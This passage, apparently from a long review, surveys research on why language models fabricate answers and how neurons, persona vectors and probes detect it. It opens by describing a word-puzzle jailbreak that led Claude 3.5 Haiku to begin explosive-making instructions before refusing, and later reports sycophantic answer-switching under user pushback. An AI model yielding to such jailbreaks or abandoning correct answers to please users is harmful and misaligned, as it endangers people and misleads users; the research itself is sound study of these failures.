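Lindsey and colleagues followed this kind of constraint token by token in a different setting, using a word puzzle to trick Haiku into starting to explain how to make an explosive, which it would normally refuse to do. Shortly after the instructions began, the model still had about a 30% chance of breaking off mid-sentence. Once it named the first ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until the clause or sentence ended. It then started a new sentence with "However" and declined to give details.

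The researchers attribute this partly to pressure to stay consistent and grammatical. Features that respond to the start of a new sentence promoted "However", and when the researchers told Haiku to use no punctuation, it kept giving the instructions for longer. This example concerns a safety refusal, and nobody seems to have run the same analysis on a fabricated answer. But the opening words of Haiku's reply about Karpathy may have created similar pressure, since admitting ignorance would have fitted better in a new sentence.

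The constraint can also come from a word that the model hasn't written yet. Researchers asked Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing those features and adding ones for "green" changed how the second line was likely to end, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined. If Haiku plans factual answers in the same way, it may sometimes choose an invented name or title before writing the words that lead up to it.

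## Is there a general tendency to fabricate that can be located in a few neurons or directions?

The fabrications described so far have different sources, such as a word in the question, an association with a familiar name or an earlier mistake in the text. They could still have something in common, such as a general readiness to answer whether or not the model has the information. If a few neurons or a single direction controlled that readiness, developers could reduce it by adjusting only those neurons or that direction. Researchers have reported both neurons and directions linked to fabrication, but the evidence that these control fabrication is much weaker than the evidence that they correlate with it.

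### Selecting neurons that predict wrong answers

In this research, a neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP sublayer. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six assistant models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that are more active when the model gives a wrong answer.

The researchers sampled ten replies from a model to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever saying that it didn't know. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer itself, since opening words such as "The answer is" are much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

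The researchers scored the contribution of neuron *j* at token *t* as

contribution(*j*, *t*) = ‖*h*(*j*, *t*)‖ / ‖*h*(*t*)‖

where *h*(*j*, *t*) is the vector that the neuron adds and *h*(*t*) is the whole output of its sublayer. If the sublayer's output has a length of 20 and the neuron's vector has a length of 0.4, the score is 0.02. They averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply.

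They then trained a classifier on a weighted sum of these scores. Only the answer tokens of wrong replies counted as positive examples. The answer tokens of correct replies and all other tokens counted as negative, so a neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact would be of little use. Training minimised

prediction error + *λ* · (|*θ*₁| + |*θ*₂| + |*θ*₃| + …)

where each *θ* is the weight of one neuron. The second term, known as an L1 penalty, drives most of the weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that keep a positive weight H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. They chose *λ* to maximise the classifier's accuracy plus the model's own score on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. The choice therefore favoured sets of neurons that the model could do without on that test.

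The selected sets made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every 1,000 neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the set was about 35 of 348,160 neurons. To test the classifiers, the researchers used one new reply per question, with equal numbers of right and wrong replies, so guessing would be correct half the time. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Test questions | Accuracy with H-Neurons | Accuracy with as many random neurons |
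|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| Natural Questions | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Questions about invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every comparison except one. On questions about invented things, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The result is still impressive because so few neurons, selected on general trivia, also predict errors in biomedicine.

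It is less certain what these neurons respond to. Questions that a model gets right ten times out of ten tend to be about well-known subjects, while those it always gets wrong tend to be about obscure ones. A neuron that responds to obscure names or unusual answers would therefore predict errors well, but switching it off wouldn't give the model the missing fact.

### The over-compliance hypothesis

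Gao and colleagues propose that fabrication is one form of "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is untrue or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what they seem to want. If H-Neurons drive this tendency, changing their activity should also affect other kinds of compliance.

The researchers multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured the results on four benchmarks:

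- FalseQA has questions with false premises, and compliance means answering without correcting the premise. One example mentions the feathers of cats.
- FaithEval supplies a passage with false information and asks questions about it. Compliance means answering from the passage.
- In the sycophancy test, the user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Compliance means switching to a wrong answer.
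- The jailbreak test pairs 390 harmful questions with text designed to get around safety training. Compliance means giving harmful information.

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average rise per unit of the factor was about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly nine and seven points over the whole range. The increase wasn't always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, sycophancy first rose and then fell.

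The breadth of the effect is the best evidence for the hypothesis, and it fits the earlier finding that steering a model towards one kind of declining often affects other kinds. But Gao and colleagues don't describe scaling random neurons by the same factors for comparison. Tripling the activity of any set of neurons might make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer or lose track of a safety rule. FaithEval is also an odd measure of over-compliance, because the model has been asked to answer from the passage.

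None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model makes up answers to ordinary factual questions. The experiments therefore show that the H-Neurons' activity predicts wrong answers and that changing it affects compliance, but the connection between these two findings remains a hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination effectively.

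### Evidence from base models

To find out when these neurons arise, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on assistant models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance in all six models and on all three sets of real questions. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was above 0.86 for the two Mistral models.

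The researchers also compared each neuron's weights before and after assistant training and ranked all neurons from 0 to 1 by how little they had changed, so an average neuron would rank 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral Small averaged about 0.97, which puts them among the neurons that changed least. The tendency was much weaker in the Gemma and Llama models, where the averages were above 0.58.

This is good evidence that the signal exists before assistant training. Gao and colleagues also connect it to the theory that pre-training itself leads to errors. But the neurons could be responding to obscure subjects, much like the base model's features for unfamiliar names, without making the model guess.

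### Why a sparse classifier makes arbitrary choices

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Detection replicated using only two to nine neurons per classifier, and the AUROC ranged from 0.612 for MedGemma on Natural Questions to 0.974 for Gemma on BioASQ. They report exceeding the original results on two of the three datasets, but they compare their AUROCs with the original accuracies, which are on a different scale.

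They then asked whether the selected neurons were special. An L1 penalty can make a classifier select one neuron over another almost arbitrarily. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on that activity to make good predictions. Any split of that weight between A and B gives the same predictions.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
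|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so it doesn't favour either neuron. If A happens to match the labels slightly better in one sample of questions, the classifier tends to put all the weight on A and drop B. In another sample it may do the reverse. An L2 penalty is lowest when the two neurons share the weight, so a classifier trained with it keeps both.

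Cavus and colleagues found signs of this problem in Gemma on all three datasets. Of the 22 neurons selected across the datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets overlapped only moderately. The number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either was 0.69 on BioASQ, 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on Natural Questions. (Two sets of ten that share six neurons would have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.) With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the highest-ranked.

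No neuron was selected for all three datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce among 348,160, but the BioASQ and Natural Questions sets shared none. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest studying it further, though it too may just stand in for a group of similar neurons.

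A classifier trained on one dataset can still work on another when the neurons identified for each don't overlap. For example, the one trained on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Different neurons evidently carry some of the same information, so a lack of overlap doesn't rule out a common signal.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, reached a similar conclusion with medical questions and four models. Selected neurons predicted wrong answers better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. Sets of 500 random neurons from one layer gave an AUROC of 0.763–0.859, almost the same as the best results for selected neurons.

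Part of that signal may have little to do with fabrication. The researchers seem to have pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA 7B, for example, got 75% of one set wrong and 7% of another. Based on the published counts, a classifier that knew only which set each question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on this model, while the probe scored 0.77. On Llama 3.1 8B, such a classifier would score 0.67 and the probe scored 0.86, so that probe must have detected something besides which set a question came from.

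### One signal or several?

If the neurons reflect a general tendency to fabricate, a classifier trained on one kind of task should work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six kinds of task. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same kind of task and 0.563 when they didn't. Some classifiers did much worse than chance. In one model, neurons that predicted errors about security flaws in code tended to predict correct answers about morality (AUROC 0.210).

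The researchers conclude that there is no universal signature of hallucination. But their tasks included judging the mood of financial news, finding flaws in code and deciding whether an action is wrong, all of which require a model to choose between a few labels. Choosing the wrong label is not much like inventing a birthday. All six transfers between the factual datasets used by Cavus and colleagues were better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. A signal common to factual questions is therefore still plausible, even if it doesn't cover every kind of error.

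A classifier's cut-off may fail on new questions even when its ranking carries over. When Cavus and colleagues applied the BioASQ classifier to Natural Questions, its ranking was better than chance (AUROC 0.646), but the decisions made with its cut-off were no better than guessing.

### Switching the neurons off

If H-Neurons cause fabrication, switching them off should reduce it. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 questions per condition, and also tried switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

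| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Accuracy fell slightly in both models when the H-Neurons were off, but this seems to be weaker support for the original causal claim than the researchers suggest. They argue that the falls were statistically significant and that random neurons didn't reproduce them. However, the significance tests compared turning off the H-Neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with intervening on random neurons. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for the H-Neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the fall with the H-Neurons off.

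The name "hallucination neurons" also fits the results poorly, because accuracy fell both when the neurons were switched off and when their output was doubled. It looks more like both changes mildly disrupted a model that uses these neurons for many answers, including correct ones.

Accuracy alone can't show whether switching the neurons off reduces fabrication, because abstentions counted as wrong. Suppose that 100 replies contain 50 correct answers and 50 fabrications. If switching the neurons off turned 20 fabrications and two correct answers into "I don't know", accuracy would fall from 50% to 48%, even though fabrications would fall from 50 to 30. The over-compliance hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern. To test it, researchers would have to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

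Other experiments found almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons they had selected in three models, and the error rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points. They describe H-Neurons as useful for detecting errors rather than for controlling them. Vankadaru and colleagues raised or lowered the activity of selected neurons and steered along two directions associated with wrong answers. After correction for multiple tests, none of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls, and stronger steering didn't help. Some of the tests had low statistical power because they contained fewer than 50 wrong answers.

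These null results don't rule out a cause spread over many neurons. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, switching off ten leaves the rest intact. On current evidence, "neurons that predict wrong answers" would be a more accurate name.

### A direction for hallucination

A direction can combine thousands of neurons, so it might capture a tendency that no small set of neurons controls. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find directions for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and applies it to six traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

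For each trait, the method uses five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions given to the model before the conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, in this case to fabricate information, and the other tells it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 replies. The method averages the model's activity over all the tokens of each reply. The persona vector is again a difference in means, between replies meant to show the trait and replies meant to avoid it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model's position along such a vector at the last token of the prompt also predicts how strongly its reply will show the trait.

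Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score the steered replies for the trait and for coherence. Adding a vector strengthened its trait, but strong steering made the text incoherent, and this happened sooner when they strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it. The coherence score also penalises hallucinations, so the two scores are not independent when the trait is hallucination.

Steering lowered scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge mentioned earlier, by no more than 0.5% for the other five traits, but by more for hallucination. The hallucination vector may interfere with recall. A model steered to make things up might also choose wrong answers it would otherwise have avoided.

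Fine-tuning can also move a model along these directions. According to the summary of the original results in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the three vectors predicted how fine-tuning on narrow data changed a model's character, and steering could reverse the changes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training examples written in an evil character shifted the model much further along the evil vector than examples of incorrect advice did, and larger shifts were associated with more evil replies after training.

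If the hallucination vector works the same way, examples of a character who makes things up should shift it more than examples that only contain mistakes. This would be a different cause of fabrication from the one Gekhman and colleagues studied, which was fine-tuning on correct answers that were new to the model.

### Do the neurons and the direction measure the same thing?

Gao and colleagues compared a model's correct and incorrect answers without asking it to invent anything. The persona vector comes from comparing replies written under an instruction to fabricate with replies written under the opposite instruction. A model told to fabricate may give a false answer even when it could give the correct one. The vector could therefore represent deliberate invention, a style full of confident detail, or the difference between answering and abstaining, if the opposite instruction leads the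 model to abstain when it can't answer correctly.

Some evidence suggests that style plays a part. Izawa and colleagues found that a few attention heads in one layer contributed strongly to the vectors for all six traits, including humour and evil. They describe these heads as mainly controlling style.

A vector named after a trait may also measure it poorly. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses seven such vectors, including one for hallucination, and treats them as "operational readouts", not as independent assessments of character. Its impoliteness vector identified contemptuous replies almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but its sycophancy vector barely distinguished replies that challenged the user from replies that didn't (0.57).

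Both findings might still have their origins in pre-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found usable persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B after 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the finished assistant model. But they studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, so the result may not extend to hallucination.

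Researchers could compare the two findings directly by checking whether the hallucination vector separates right from wrong answers to ordinary questions when the model hasn't been told to fabricate. They could also test whether the vectors that H-Neurons add to the residual stream point in the same direction as the hallucination vector. If neither were true, the two findings would be about different things that are both called "hallucination".

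## Can a model's internal state reveal that it is fabricating?

A signal inside a model can be a useful warning of fabrication even if it doesn't control it. The H-Neurons predicted wrong answers even though switching them off did little. A system could withhold or check an answer whenever such a signal appeared, and researchers have looked for one since at least 2022. They have found that a model's activity often shows that it has little information about a subject, but is a much weaker guide to whether an answer about a familiar subject is true. This is a narrower result than researchers have often described when they say that models "know" when they are wrong.

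### From asking the model to reading its activity

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models predict their own correctness in two ways. For P(True), a model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, without considering a particular answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, so claims they rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. P(IK) also worked to some extent on new kinds of task, though it was less well calibrated on them. P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant source material, as it should if it reflects the information available to the model.

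In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell looked at models' internal activity. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, recorded the activity in five layers, and trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning the subject matter.

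However, the network learned from statements that the researchers supplied, and recognising someone else's false statement is different from registering that one is making something up. *Truth is Universal* (2024) also points out that the training statements were all affirmative, so it is unclear how the network would treat "Paris is not in France". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of the statements and concluded that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

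### Where the error signal is

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers. They let base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer freely, and excluded replies in which the model declined to answer. Earlier studies had usually read the models' internal activity at the end of the question or the end of the reply. Orgad and colleagues also read it at the words that make an answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows the probes' AUROCs for the assistant models on TriviaQA.

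| Where the probe reads | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

On maths problems, moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.92 in Mistral and 0.95 in Llama. The probes also did better than P(True), a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, which scored at most 0.74 on TriviaQA.

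The probes transferred poorly, though. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but seldom did much better than a simple score based on the answer's token probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Even the raw transfer figures overstate how useful the probes would be, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. A probe that tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones does show that the two tasks have something in common, but anyone who used it without knowing about the reversal would trust the wrong answers.

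In a controlled test of three models with about 7 billion parameters each, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that nearly all of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between average activity on examples with and without hallucinations. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance, and a simple linear probe with an AUROC of 0.952 matched or beat twelve more complex designs. The high score comes from paired examples and may not hold in ordinary use. The finding is compatible with detectors transferring poorly between tasks, because the signal could be simple within each task and still point in different directions for different tasks.

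Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the signal adds anything to what the model's answers already show. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The model's activity must therefore have contained information about correctness that did not determine its usual answers.

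### Measuring disagreement between answers

A different approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version that compares meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question from the model.
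2. Group answers that imply each other in the context of the question. A second language model makes these comparisons.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, the last step uses only the share *p* of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

The full version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but performs about the same. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. With made-up counts, the calculation gives the following results.

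| Ten sampled answers | Shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name G12C, each in different words | 1 | 0 |
| Seven name G12C and three G12D | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Five, three and two name different targets | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 |
| Each names a different target | 0.1 each | 2.30 |

A calculation based on exact wording would also give the first row 2.30, even though the model is perfectly consistent. Grouping can also go wrong. Asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

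Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wording, and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final internal state. For longer texts, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim. This also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true.

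The method misses any error the model repeats consistently. If all ten answers wrongly named G12D, the entropy would be 0, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and try to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They attribute confabulations to missing knowledge and treat consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned in training, as a separate problem.

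But a model with a strong default guess can answer consistently, and so look confident, about someone it has no information on. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would have had high entropy, but when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "unknown name" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it gave chess an 88% probability of being Michael Batkin's sport. About nine in ten sampled answers would then be chess, and a nine-to-one split has an entropy of only 0.33.

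### Flagging invented details as they appear

Sampling ten answers is slow, and a long reply may mix true and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They collected long replies from five assistant models and had Claude Sonnet 4 check each detail with web searches. They counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information.

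The main probe calculates a probability for every token *i* from the residual stream *h* near the end of the network:

*p*(*i*) = *σ*(*w* · *h*(*i*) + *b*)

*w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Training gradually shifted the emphasis from labelling every token to finding the most informative one. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small changes to the model itself. The following AUROCs are for Llama 3.3 70B.

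| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical replies (not used in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (not used in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with semantic entropy well ahead of a probe. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference, since Farquhar and colleagues trained their probe on 400 labelled examples per question set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 replies. Semantic entropy also had to be adapted to long replies, which suit it less well. Even with the larger training set, the linear probe scored lower on TriviaQA than the plain entropy of the model's predictions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.92 against 0.94).

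The labels limit what we can conclude from these scores. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The method also isn't designed to detect false claims that connect real things, such as crediting a real paper to a real person who didn't write it, because none of the names are invented.

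Probes trained on long replies also worked well on short ones, with a loss of less than 0.05 in AUROC. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long replies, regardless of how much training data they had. Most earlier work used short answers, so its results may overstate how well probes work on the long replies people often ask for.

### Does the signal come from self-knowledge?

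Obeso and colleagues also tested each model's probe on text written by the other four models, and the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The reading model had not written the text, so its activity couldn't record whether the model that wrote it was guessing. The probe must have relied on something the reading model computed as it read, such as whether a detail fitted what it had learned about the subject.

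Results across model sizes support this interpretation. Larger models were better judges, but all the probes were less accurate on text written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state correct facts that a smaller judge hasn't learned and so can't distinguish from fabrications.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for replies that should stick to a source document. A probe on one model detected unsupported text written by other models. The study doesn't compare this with probes on the writing models' own activity, so it can't show how much information is lost by using a different model. Its results also varied with how common errors were. At a fixed cut-off, F1 (which combines precision and recall) was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 for two models whose replies contained errors roughly 10% of the time.

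A model may still have information about its own answers that a reader lacks. The probe's choices among 30 samples show that the model's internal activity can favour an answer it seldom gives. But successful detection alone doesn't show that a model "knows" it is fabricating, because a well-informed reader has access to much of the same signal.

### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang and colleagues, makes the most direct case against the claim. The paper, first titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, argues that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling information about a subject, and that recall can produce a false answer as easily as a true one. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly give the city as the place where he built his career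 and wrongly give it as his birthplace.

To separate such errors from guesses, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 facts to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". This threshold is strict, so the second group includes errors that depended moderately on the subject. In Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated.

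Associated errors closely resembled correct answers at every stage of recall. The vectors for their subjects were about as long, and attention carried about as much information from the subject's name to the answer position. For unassociated errors, the vectors were shorter and attention carried less information. The researchers then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers.

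| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, shown in the last row, involve no model activity, yet they identify unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe. Much of what an error probe detects may therefore be the subject's obscurity. That makes the probe useful for obscure subjects, where guesses are common. On the most viewed subjects, though, 14% of all Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Roughly three in ten errors on these subjects were therefore associated errors, which probes mostly miss.

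The fine-tuning results mentioned earlier fit this account. After training on unassociated errors, Llama abstained on 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, and no more often on questions that led to associated errors. It evidently did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

The conclusion that internal states can't reveal these errors is still somewhat too strong. The best AUROC was 0.69, which is poor but well above chance. The probe also used the final layer, apparently before the model wrote its answer. But Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer itself, usually in the middle to later layers. A probe applied after the model has written "Chicago" might detect a conflict with Honolulu. Repeating the comparison at the answer tokens would be a fairer test.

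### Confident errors

Cheang and colleagues classify errors by how the model produced them, whereas *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi and colleagues, examines how certain the model was. Simhi and colleagues again used questions that a model could answer correctly, but added text such as a child's request for help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

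Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the certain side of the cut-off. Assistant models were worse than base models. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about a fifth of the assistant version's had 0.9 or higher. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, since Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

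Some of these errors recurred across prompts. For the Mistral assistant model on TriviaQA, the confident errors under two quite different prompts overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. One of the prompts, the story about a weak student, also encouraged guessing, but the child's request did not, and it still led to confident errors.

All three measures of certainty depend on what the model is likely to say. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on semantic entropy to catch every error, but weaker evidence against probes, which might detect something else. Results from Orgad and colleagues suggest that probes would also perform poorly. They trained separate probes to recognise different patterns across 30 sampled answers. The AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for questions on which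 the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

### Which fabrications a probe can catch

If a model makes up a sport for Michael Batkin, a probe would probably flag the answer, because the model has little information about him. The probe might do so even if the model answered "chess" every time, which would keep semantic entropy low. Haiku's claim that Andrej Karpathy wrote a famous paper would be harder to catch, since the model has a lot of information about both him and the field. Simhi and colleagues' example, in which a model has stored Greenland's national animal but names the Arctic fox, would also be hard to catch unless the probe can compare the answer with the stored fact.

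When a model recalls an error from its training data, its internal activity may look just like it does when the model recalls a true fact, so we shouldn't expect a probe trained on that activity to detect that the source was wrong.

Detection also works better for some kinds of unanswerable question than for others, as it did for the classifier built on the commit-abstain circuit. A single "hallucination" score averages cases a probe detects easily with cases it mostly misses, so the score depends heavily on the mix of questions.

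### Acting on the warning

The simplest use of a probe is to stop the reply when a token's score gets too high and output "I don't know" instead. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B answered about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were correct. Lowering the cut-off made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical.

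In long replies, the LoRA probe catches about 72% of invented details if it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. In a reply with 80 correct details and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented details and eight of the correct ones. A system that abandoned a reply at the first flag would rarely finish a reply like this.

LoRA probes can also change the model they monitor. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising shifts in the model's predictions during training, which preserved the model's general performance and lowered the probes' AUROC only slightly. They also observed anecdotally that some probes trained with a weak penalty made the model express uncertainty more often.

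### Training on a probe's verdict

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used probes to train a model. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Gemma 3 12B and the same kind of long factual questions. Their system has three stages:

1. One probe finds factual claims in a reply, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination.
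2. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes score retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores. Gemma also checks that the response is readable and on topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels for training the probes. The probes then replaced Gemini during reinforcement learning, which reduced the estimated cost of scoring the first 300 steps from about $344,000 to $3,800.

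The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, using the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model alone accounted for less than half of that reduction.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the reply reduce later false claims | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims directly | 13 |

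The middle row shows the reverse of snowballing, because seeing an earlier claim corrected makes the model more careful for the rest of the reply. When the researchers kept the corrections out of the reply, the reduction fell to 31%. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction with the probes and with corrections placed in the reply. The 58% reduction was therefore measured with a monitor attached to the model, and a developer who released only the trained model should expect a reduction of about 10%.

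The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those and properly retracted another 36%, so about a third of all hallucinations were corrected or properly retracted. About one in seven of the monitor's flags marked a sound claim, which the model might then have retracted needlessly.

Other drawbacks were modest. The trained model made as many factual claims per reply as the original, about 63, although placing corrections in the reply lowered this to 59. Its score on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally caused the rest of a reply to break down. Gemini judged the final results with much the same procedure that had produced the training labels, so its mistakes could have affected both. The researchers did check samples by hand.

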